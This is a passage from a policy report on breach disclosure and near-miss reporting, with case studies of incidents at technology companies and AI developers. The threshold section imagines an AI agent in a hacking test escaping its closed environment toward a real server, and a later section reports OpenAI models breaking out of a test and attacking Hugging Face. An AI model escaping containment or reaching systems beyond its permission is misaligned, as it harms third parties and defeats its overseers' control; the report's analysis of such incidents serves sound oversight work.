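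Some of the paper's near misses were also partly losses. The misspelt word comes from the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, where thieves had already taken some money before the employee's question prevented a further loss of about $850–870 million. Similarly, when a researcher stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, it was a near miss only for organisations that the ransomware had not yet reached. A reporting system needs rules for classifying such cases so that different companies record the same event in the same way.

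*Learning From Safety Science*, a review by Ebert and colleagues (2025) in the Journal of Cybersecurity, sets out what a good reporting system for cyber incidents needs. According to van Steen and colleagues, the review treats near misses as an integral part of such a system but concludes that cybersecurity has only examples of them, not a clear definition. Van Steen and colleagues add that current datasets mostly cover successful attacks and malicious software. The evidence that near-miss reporting would improve cybersecurity is therefore still mainly an analogy with aviation.

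The analogy is weaker in some respects. Two companies' data centres are much less alike than two aircraft of the same model, so a lesson from one company may not apply to another. Attackers might also read safety reports and change their behaviour in response, which is not a concern with hazards such as storms.

### Voluntary or compulsory reports from AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, favours voluntary channels. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates formal reports, which a company sends to an authority after a defined event, from a continuing exchange of information between companies and others. It includes near misses and other early warnings in the continuing exchange.

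The Forum argues that a broad reporting duty would overwhelm officials with reports and that companies would interpret vague wording differently. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Its members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run their private channel under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The agreement also covers dangerous capabilities, and members may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at its members, but it gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check.

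Others want to require some early warnings, as Arnold and Llerena proposed and New York's first bill would have done. In R Street's article on a federal cyber reporting law, *From 'partner' to 'regulatory enforcer'*, an expert named Bolton recommends broad definitions because an incident that seems minor could be a clue to another attack like SolarWinds.

Aviation partly supports both sides. Reporting near misses to NASA's ASRS is voluntary, as the Forum would prefer, but the system operates alongside compulsory accident investigations. The Forum's channel lacks several features that made the ASRS trustworthy. Its information goes to the reporters' competitors rather than a neutral body, and the public gets no database. Most importantly, the ASRS accepts reports from individuals, so a mechanic can report a problem that an airline would rather ignore. An engineer at an AI developer has no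 equivalent right to use the Forum's channel, which belongs to its member companies.

The Forum's members would also have to carry out any new duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. Their argument about noise could still be right, but a voluntary channel can miss the most alarming cases if those are the ones companies least want others to see.

### Noise, lawsuits, attackers and anonymity

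Noise is manageable if people write the reports. The ASRS receives over 10,000 a month, and its analysts quickly classify most of them and study only some in detail. An AI developer's monitoring software could produce that many alerts in a morning, so a reporting system must accept only events that a person has examined. It would also need staff who understand AI systems, and they are scarce and expensive, so each report would cost more to process than the $24 NASA spends.

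Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers who oversee breach investigations increasingly tell the investigators not to write a final report. The lawyers also often refuse to give documents to regulators or insurers, in case the client loses its legal right to keep them confidential. A near miss creates less immediate risk of a lawsuit than a breach, but a report about it could later help a customer prove that the company knew about a weakness and failed to fix it.

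Legislators could reduce this risk by barring courts from using the reports as evidence. Bellovin notes that US crash investigators' reports already have similar protection. Customers could still demand the company's own logs and emails, so a company could not keep evidence out of court by putting it in a report. The protection should end if the company hid a breach or lied, as the FAA's immunity does not cover deliberate violations.

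A detailed report could teach attackers which defences work, although the attacker who failed has already seen some of them, and a company can fix the weakness before anyone publishes the lesson. The workshop report suggests public reports with secret appendices. It also argues that leaving out basic failures, such as the lack of a second login check, protects little because attackers would quickly discover them. This argument is less convincing for the unusual defences a developer might build against a state, and those details should stay confidential.

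Anonymity is the part of the aviation model that fits cybersecurity worst. *Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* points out that a report about one of the many flights landing at Chicago's O'Hare airport is easier to anonymize than a report about one company's breach. It argues that a near miss reveals less about the company. For example, many companies could report finding an intruder trying to exploit a known flaw, but only one lost the data of 145 million people. There are so few frontier developers, however, that even a mention of a chip or a product might identify one.

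They would have to rely on confidentiality instead. The receiving body would know who had reported, as NASA does at first, but would publish only the lesson, such as "check that backup copies of model weights have the same protection as the originals". It could also pool their reports with those from cloud providers and other software companies, which would make each source harder to guess. The published lessons would help developers defend themselves, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from them about any particular developer. Outsiders could still ask an auditor to confirm that the developer reports its near misses and acts on them.

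### A workable threshold

A developer could report a near miss when two conditions are met:

1. At least one safeguard failed, so that a person or an AI system could go further than the company intended.
2. After that failure, only one more safeguard, or luck, prevented a serious loss. Serious losses would include the theft of model weights, unreleased models or important training methods, tampering with a model, and unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

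This would exclude blocked emails and most failed logins, and it would not require a company to predict a catastrophe. The company would need a map of the safeguards around its most valuable assets, which it should have anyway. It could send a short notice within ten days, the ASRS's limit, and explain the causes later. The Forum's concern about rushed reports would then apply only to the first notice.

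The threshold should first be applied in a voluntary channel run by a neutral body, with legal protection and the option for employees to report directly. After a year or two, officials would know roughly how many events it captures and could make reporting compulsory if the number was manageable. They could also use audits to check for serious cases that companies had left out.

Three invented events show how the threshold would work.

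In the first case, a thief has tricked an employee out of a password but lacks the code from the employee's phone. The account gives access only to email, and the thief would have needed two more permissions to reach any model weights. The company should record the event and warn its staff but does not need to report it. If the password and code would have been enough to copy weights directly, the code was the last safeguard, and the company should report the event.

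In the second, an engineer accidentally gives anyone with the link access to a storage folder containing an unreleased model. A colleague notices six days later, and complete access logs show that no outsider opened it. Only luck prevented a theft, so the company should report this even though there was no attacker. If the logs covered only four of the six days, the company could not be confident that this was a near miss and should treat it as a possible breach.

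In the third, an AI agent taking a hacking test finds a flaw in its closed environment and tries to reach a real company's server. Only a network rule blocks the connection. The developer should report this, since a similar failure without such a rule could end like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. If the server were a decoy that the testers had built inside a second closed environment, the agent would still have been well contained, and the developer could record the attempt as a test result.

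## Case reports: how technology companies have disclosed or hidden breaches

Disclosure and reporting rules depend on companies telling the truth and getting their facts right. Six breaches show how well technology companies have done both in their own accounts. In five, the intruders accessed more than personal data. The sixth, at Uber, involved only personal data but led to a criminal conviction for hiding the breach.

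### Google, 2009–2010

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that attackers in China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. It told the public on January 12, 2010, in a blog post, *A new approach to China* (2010). Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, called the disclosure an "unusual step".

Drummond said the attackers had apparently got into only two Gmail accounts, where they saw account details and subject lines but not the contents of messages. They had also attacked at least twenty other large companies, which Google was notifying. Google said it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine, even if that meant closing it.

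Drummond did not say which intellectual property the attackers had taken. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* summarises a later New York Times story, in which a person with knowledge of the investigation said that the thieves had copied the source code of Gaia, the password system for almost all of Google's services, but not the passwords themselves. The Japan Times (2013) reported that, according to current and former officials, the hackers had also reached a database of US surveillance targets. China could have learned from it which of its spies the Americans were watching.

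Neither story contradicts Google's post. But a reader of the post in January 2010 could not have known whether the stolen "intellectual property" was a minor program or the code behind nearly all of Google's logins. Google had good reason not to mention the surveillance database, since surveillance orders from courts are usually secret.

### Uber, 2016–2017

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers from its online storage. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's data security.

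Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, handled a 2016 data theft as a "bug bounty", a payment that companies offer to outside researchers who find flaws. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025) reports that they also had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Uber did not tell the public for a year, until new managers investigated the breach and disclosed it in November 2017.

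A bug bounty is meant for people who report a flaw without exploiting it to steal data. By using one here, Uber recorded a breach as if it were a vulnerability. An outsider who knew only that Uber ran a bounty programme might have taken the programme as a sign of openness.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the Commission's investigation and of misprision, or knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. He received three years' probation. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and again in an amended opinion that November (McKeown, 2025, *USA v. Sullivan*). Judge McKeown wrote that the verdict underscored "the importance of transparency even in failure situations" (quoted in The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). In March 2026, Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

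The conviction does not create a general duty to disclose breaches. Obstruction requires an official proceeding, and misprision generally requires an act of concealment, not just silence. An AI developer that said nothing about stolen model weights would probably commit neither offence if nobody was investigating it.

### Microsoft, 2023–2024

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read Microsoft-hosted email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Microsoft's login system lets users into their accounts by issuing digital passes called tokens, which it creates using a secret number called a signing key. The hackers had one of these keys, so they could issue their own tokens.

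The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents. The Board found that the State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. The department used a custom alert based on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. It told Microsoft on June 16, and Microsoft disclosed the breach on July 11.

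Notifying the victims also went badly, as some mistook Microsoft's messages for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, and learned from the FBI a month later that someone had broken into his account.

On September 6, Microsoft explained how the hackers had probably obtained the key. According to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), a system crash in 2021 saved the key in a file called a crash dump. Staff then moved the file to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft said its technical investigation "has concluded". The Stack reported that many security experts welcomed the post, including a former National Security Agency employee who said it had "reset the bar" for transparency.

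Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November that it had realised this soon after publishing the post but had not decided when to correct it. It also told the Board that the errors were "not material", and declined to describe its discussions about a correction because they were confidential legal advice. It corrected the post on March 12, 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

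The Board disagreed that the errors were unimportant. Customers who thought Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not properly judge the risk of staying. In fact, Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, so it could not be sure it had closed the route they used. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the hackers had taken other keys.

The experts who praised the post may have taken its detail as a sign of accuracy. Microsoft did admit in the post that it had no logs showing the theft, and it called the crash dump only the "most probable mechanism". But its description of the flaws it had fixed made that guess sound more certain.

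### Okta, 2023

Okta runs login systems for more than 18,000 organisations. On October 2, 2023, one of them, the security company BeyondTrust, told Okta that it had detected an attack on one of its own Okta administrator accounts. The intruder had got into the system where Okta's customers send files for technical support. The Record reported that Okta took about two more weeks to shut the intruder out.

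KrebsOnSecurity (2023) first reported the Okta breach on October 20, when Okta said that it affected a "very small number" of customers. Okta's security chief told customers who had not heard from the company that the breach had not affected them or their support requests (Bradbury, 2023, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*).

On November 3, 2023, Okta announced in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) that it had "finalized" its investigation. The intruder had accessed files from 134 customers, less than 1% of the total. Some files contained session tokens, which a thief can use to take over a logged-in user's account.

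Okta staff then reviewed their work and recreated the reports that the intruder had run. One listed the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, according to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023). By November 29, news outlets were reporting that the breach, previously put at under 1% of customers, had affected nearly all of them.

The two figures describe different losses. A stolen session token can let a thief in immediately, while a name and email address mainly help a thief write a convincing fraudulent message. The figure of 134 customers may therefore still be right for the more dangerous theft. Okta's serious mistake was telling everyone else they had nothing to worry about, since people who don't expect fraudulent messages are more likely to fall for them.

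### Cloudflare, 2023–2024

The intruder at Okta stole one access token and three sets of account credentials belonging to Cloudflare, an Okta customer that protects and speeds up websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloudflare Suffers Breach After Failing to Rotate Stolen Okta Credentials* (2024) reports that Cloudflare did not replace them and that a suspected state hacker used them to break into Cloudflare's systems.

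From November 14 to 17, the hacker explored systems including Cloudflare's internal wiki and its database of software bugs. The hacker connected again on November 20 and 21, apparently only to test that the access still worked. On November 22, the hacker returned, set up lasting access and got into the system that held Cloudflare's source code. Cloudflare detected the intrusion on November 23, cut off the hacker's access the next day and brought in the security company CrowdStrike on November 26 to investigate independently. CrowdStrike finished on January 31, 2024, and Cloudflare published a long account of the breach on February 1.

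In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas stressed that the hacker had not affected any Cloudflare customer data or systems. Laws about personal data therefore gave the company little reason to publish. The material the hacker accessed was similar in kind to what OpenAI lost in 2023, when OpenAI decided that a theft of internal discussions did not need a public announcement.

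Cloudflare's example shows that a company can describe the loss of internal documents in detail, including its own mistakes, when no customer has lost anything. The breach was also easier to disclose than most, because Cloudflare had found the hacker itself within ten days and could name another company as the source of the stolen credentials.

### F5, 2025

F5 sells equipment and software that manage internet traffic for companies and government agencies. It detected an intrusion on August 9, 2025, and disclosed it on October 15. According to F5's SEC filing, described in SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025), a state hacker had kept long-term access to the company's systems and taken some of the source code for BIG-IP, its main product, along with information about vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet made public.

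A spy can use the source code and the list of flaws to look for ways into the networks of F5's customers. The US cybersecurity agency called the breach an "imminent threat" to federal networks and told agencies to install F5's updates, in most cases by October 22.

F5's customers had used the equipment for 67 days without knowing this. F5 had told law enforcement, though, and it wrote in the filing that the Justice Department had approved a delay, which the SEC's disclosure rule allows for national security or public safety. An earlier announcement could have led other attackers to look for the same flaws before customers could fix them.

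The filing did not give the date when the hacker first got in. Bloomberg's sources put it at least 12 months before F5 noticed, according to BeyondMachines (2025). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that independent reviewers had found no evidence of tampering with F5's source code or the process that turns it into finished products. How reassuring this is depends partly on how far back F5's logs go. Microsoft's investigators, for example, found no evidence of how the company's key was stolen because the relevant logs no longer existed.

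### How the accounts held up

| Company | Who noticed | Time from learning of the breach to public disclosure | What outsiders learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | About four weeks | Press reports named the stolen code and a surveillance database |
| Uber | The hackers told Uber | About a year | Uber had paid the hackers to keep quiet |
| Microsoft | US State Department | 25 days | Microsoft did not know how it had lost the key |
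| Okta | A customer | 18 days | The intruder took contact details for nearly all customers |
| Cloudflare | Cloudflare | 70 days | No major correction |
| F5 | F5 | 67 days | The hacker had reportedly had access for at least a year |

In all the cases where the public account changed, the breach came to look worse. In another Microsoft breach, the company disclosed in January 2024 that Russian hackers had read some of its corporate email, then added about two months later that they had also accessed source code and internal systems. Investigators find more as they work, and companies have little reason to start with a high estimate. An early figure such as "less than 1%" is therefore best read as a minimum.

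Okta and Microsoft disclosed fastest and later had to correct themselves, but their most important errors were in statements they presented as the results of finished investigations. Their corrections therefore don't necessarily show that companies should wait to disclose. Microsoft published its crash dump theory 82 days after the State Department's warning, longer than Cloudflare took to publish its whole account.

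A clear statement that it had a theory but no proof would have helped Microsoft more than extra time. The Board recommended that cloud companies tell customers what the companies know and don't know about an incident, and correct significant errors promptly. It also wanted them to tell the US government when they suspect a state is behind an attack, even where no law requires it.

A correction can count in a company's favour. Okta found its own mistake by rechecking its work, and announced it 26 days after the statement it corrected. Microsoft took 188 days to issue its correction, and had known about the error for most of that time. An outsider who only counted corrections would rate the two companies equally, and would rate a company that never checked its first account above both.

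These six cases cannot show how often companies stay silent, because all six breaches became public. The attack on Google provides rare evidence of undisclosed breaches, because the same campaign hit many companies. *Adobe Investigates Cyber-attack* (Prince, 2010) reports that Adobe announced an attack on the same day Google did and said it had no evidence that anyone had taken sensitive information. According to the Board's report, the campaign had more than two dozen victims, including Yahoo, Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley. Only Google both confirmed that it was a victim and publicly blamed China. Some of the others may not have noticed the attack until Google told them, but they could have disclosed it after that.

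### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Board's report on Microsoft contained far more detail than the company had published. The stolen key was created in 2016 and should have stopped working in 2021. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It did not yet have an automatic way to replace keys or an alert for old ones. The other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, had rebuilt its login systems after the 2009 attack so that they could check whether Google had issued a given credential. The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

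The Board did this without the power to compel evidence. It interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully, but a less willing company could have refused. The Board also could not choose its own cases, which only the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of the cybersecurity agency could assign. It completed three reviews after its first members took their seats in February 2022, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026).

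In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all the Board's members, saying it wanted to cut costs. The members were in the early stages of investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. A former member told Axios that any successors would probably have to start from scratch (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Four Democratic senators asked for the Board's return in May 2025, but it still had no members in November 2026.

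Some members of the old Board came from private companies, and Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that nothing held it accountable for conflicts of interest. The objection was reasonable, since a member who works for a cloud company could gain from a harsh report on a competitor. It supports stricter rules about who sits on a board. Without a board, companies investigate themselves, and Rosenzweig (2026) argued in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, after a series of large outages, that their explanations may be accurate but are also self-serving.

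Two bills would create a successor that covers AI. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board that could subpoena evidence. It would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced a bipartisan bill for a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the cybersecurity agency. Both bills are in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027.

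## Case reports: intrusions, leaks and spying at AI developers

Most of those six companies announced their breaches themselves, even if the first account was wrong or, at Uber, a year late. At OpenAI and Anthropic, news of intrusions and leaks has more often come from journalists, outside researchers or prosecutors. Little of what the two developers lost was personal data, so laws that cover only personal data would have required them to disclose very little.

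### The theft from OpenAI's staff forum, 2023

The New York Times revealed the 2023 theft from OpenAI on July 4, 2024, in a story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Two people who knew about the incident told the Times that the hacker had copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology but had not reached the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives had told the staff about the theft at a meeting in April 2023.

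The executives kept the theft from the public because it involved no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign state, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security and did not report it to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. No disclosure law required them to tell the public or the FBI.

Not calling the FBI is harder to defend than keeping quiet in public. A private individual can sell stolen files to a government, and the FBI is better placed than a technology company to work out who a hacker works for. Keeping quiet in public was more reasonable then than it would be now, because the models were less dangerous. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that they were not much more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that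 the company's latest model probably would not do society great harm if someone else had it.

Some employees worried that a foreign government could do what this hacker had done. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in a memo that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop China and other countries from stealing its secrets. The memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to a November 2026 Reuters story that NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

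Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises Aschenbrenner's account of the memo in a podcast interview. He first showed it to colleagues and a few leaders. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members and received an official warning for doing so. He says that when OpenAI fired him in 2024, it told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal.

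The two sides also disagree about the order of events. OpenAI told the Times that it had dealt with the theft and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, the theft cannot have happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo. Either one side has the order wrong or OpenAI had two incidents and only one is public.

OpenAI said little about the theft itself. It told Jackson that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". More than two years later, Reuters reported that the hacker had taken details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI replied that the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether employees kept important technical details out of those channels. The public also doesn't know who the hacker was or what happened to the copied material.

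### Mercor and Claude Code, spring 2026

In spring 2026, two incidents within five days exposed material from leading AI developers. Intelligize's *When “We’ll Lock It Up” Stops Working* reports that in the first, hackers broke into Mercor, a $10 billion startup that recruits people to help train AI models. The hackers gained access to training data from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

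Days later, Anthropic accidentally released more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. Within hours, people had copied the code to thousands of pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

The release of the Claude Code source was a security incident but not a breach, because nobody broke in to get it. Anthropic could not keep the release secret because the code was already public. A rival or an attacker could study the code but could not use it to run the Claude model, which is separate.

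### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The information stolen from Mercor soon helped outsiders reach a restricted model. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected companies for defensive work because it considered the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*, a Reuters story in The Standard, says that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where to find the model partly from the Mercor material, according to Fortune (2026).

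Bloomberg broke the news two weeks later. The group still had access and had used the model regularly, though reportedly only for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign that the access extended further.

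Anthropic's statement did not make clear whether the company had noticed the group before Bloomberg's report. It probably had not, since it would have had little reason to leave the access open had it known. In that case, its monitoring missed two weeks of regular use of one of its most closely guarded models.

No personal data was stolen in the incident, so breach notification laws did not apply. California's SB 53 probably did not either, because nobody was injured and there was no report that the group had copied the model's weights. The closest fit was the EU Code of Practice's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches. It is debatable whether unauthorised use of a model would count, and any report would have been confidential anyway.

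### Researchers inside OpenAI's code, July 2026

On July 25, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached OpenAI's main code repository. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that they were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme. They submitted a harmless change to the code as proof, then stopped and reported the flaws. They said they had not studied or downloaded the code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500.

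The public learned of the intrusion 55 days after it happened, when Hacktron announced it on September 18. OpenAI says the repository contains neither all of its code nor its model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under tighter control. One of the researchers told the New York Times that he could also have gained full access to employees' Slack messages.

OpenAI's first response to the researchers was hostile, according to a Times story published in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the flaws. He later apologised, and the company thanked them. A company that treats researchers this way may hear about fewer of its flaws, which would weaken its security while making its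 record look better.

### Researchers in Anthropic's Slack, October 2026

Anthropic had a similar experience with Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The Washington Post revealed the episode, and Inc. Russia summarises its story in detail. Cathedral, which was also working under a bug bounty programme, tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, then turned to business software that other companies supply to Anthropic. Within 12 hours, its AI agents had found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced models.

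Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October, and the Post published its story later that month. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* says the story came out hours after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. The word "some" suggests that the monitoring missed the rest. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else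 had used the same flaws.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not revealing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so it could benefit from an alarming report. But Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, examined the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

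Both programmes invited outsiders to look for flaws, so whether either intrusion was a breach is debatable and depends on whether the researchers stayed within the rules. Both are still evidence of weak security, because a spy could have used the same flaws and would not have reported them.

### The recording device at OpenAI, September 2026

On September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in the back of a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that somebody had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. OpenAI put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, it later filmed OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan checking behind the television.

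The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9. Prosecutors announced the case on October 13, charging him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They have not yet proved the charge in court.

OpenAI had reported the device to the FBI, and it publicly confirmed the case on the day prosecutors announced it. No disclosure law appears to have required either step. OpenAI's 13 days of public silence were sensible, because an announcement could have warned the suspect. The company also handled this incident more cautiously than the 2023 theft, when it decided for itself that the hacker was no threat to national security.

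OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) that it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That list leaves out conversations, which a hidden recorder would be most likely to capture. According to the complaint, meetings in the room frequently covered confidential research, product plans and technical progress.

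It is not publicly known whether any recordings left the building. The FBI found a second recorder in a bag Alfozan had left in another room. The complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings. Reuters later reported, citing a court filing, that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI, October 2026

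Fireworks AI provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, it discovered that criminals had stolen account and billing information, along with digital keys. On October 24, intruders reached its development machines through one of its cloud providers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they could access internal company data, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data.

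Fireworks hired the security company Palo Alto Networks to investigate and published an updated account of both breaches on November 9. Fireworks said the first breach affected a "limited number" of customer accounts, and that it had notified every customer affected by either breach. It did not name the criminals or say how many customers were affected.

One of those customers, the software company Notion, published its own timeline. Fireworks first notified Notion on November 2, 27 days after discovering the first breach and nine days after the second intrusion. Notion disconnected its systems and deleted the data it held with Fireworks. On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might also have accessed data about Notion's own customers, so Notion had to start another investigation. The timeline doesn't show which breach exposed the data, so Fireworks may have taken either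 one week or four to warn Notion.

### How the incidents became public

The following table covers the incidents at the three developers.

| Incident | What someone reached | Who made it public | Delay | Covered by a rule limited to personal data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Discussions of model design | New York Times | About 15 months after the staff meeting | No |
| Claude Code | A product's source code | Anthropic, by accident | None | No |
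| Mythos Preview | Use of a restricted model | Bloomberg | Two weeks after first access | No |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | Staff accounts and source code | The researchers | 55 days after access | At most the staff accounts |
| Recorder at OpenAI | Possibly executives' conversations | Prosecutors; OpenAI confirmed | 13 days after discovery | No |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Slack messages, personnel and sales data | Washington Post | About three weeks after the report to Anthropic | Only the personal details |
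| Fireworks AI | Billing data, keys and datasets | Fireworks | At most 34 days after it discovered the first breach | Only the personal details |

Fireworks was the only company to announce its breaches on its own initiative, although OpenAI has done so when users' data was involved. After a security incident at its supplier Mixpanel, OpenAI published answers to users' questions, said it was notifying everyone affected and stopped using Mixpanel in its products. OpenAI could therefore explain an incident publicly, but it did not announce the loss of its own technical secrets in 2023.

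The table does not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic intended to hide the 2026 incidents. Companies rarely announce what bug bounty researchers find, and they need time to fix the flaws. OpenAI also had a criminal investigation to protect. Like the six earlier cases, the table leaves out any incident that is still secret.

A disclosure rule limited to personal data would have missed four of the seven incidents. For the other three, it would have produced notices about the less important losses. After Cathedral's intrusion, for example, Anthropic might have had to tell a business partner that someone had seen its employees' contact details, but it would not have had to mention the Slack messages about advanced models.

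Newer rules would not have helped much either. None of the 2026 incidents appears to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the time, so the SEC's rule did not apply.

Several of the incidents also began outside the developer. Mercor's breach exposed other companies' training data and helped people find Mythos, Cathedral got in through outside software, and the second intrusion at Fireworks started at a cloud provider. Someone who reads only a developer's own announcements could miss supplier breaches that put its secrets at risk. Intelligize notes that listed companies must describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers. But many of these descriptions are generic.

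### Warnings from employees

Employees have also given outsiders security information that their companies did not volunteer. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

They complained that most of OpenAI's code was in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work, and that much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models.

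The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two employees had warned executives by email about poor monitoring during tests of new models. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The exchange took place months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

Outside researchers described a similar lack of urgency. The Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The foundation said its report languished until one of its analysts contacted people he knew at OpenAI. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and mentioned it in its release notes without giving details.

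OpenAI answered that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokesperson told the Times that the company acted immediately on flaws researchers reported, but acknowledged "a need to move faster".

These answers mostly describe current practice, so they do not contradict complaints about earlier years. The employees were anonymous, and people who speak to journalists may be unusually dissatisfied. But Hacktron's access to the shared repository supports one of the employees' main concerns, and OpenAI has since acted as though it needed stronger defences. In August 2026, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

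In early November, after Reuters asked about the complaints, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. It also raised the top reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000, including bonuses, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Hacktron had received $6,500 for reaching OpenAI's source code.

RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that an Anthropic developer resigned publicly in September and accused the company of taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary services such as Slack. In October, Cathedral reached some of those discussions.

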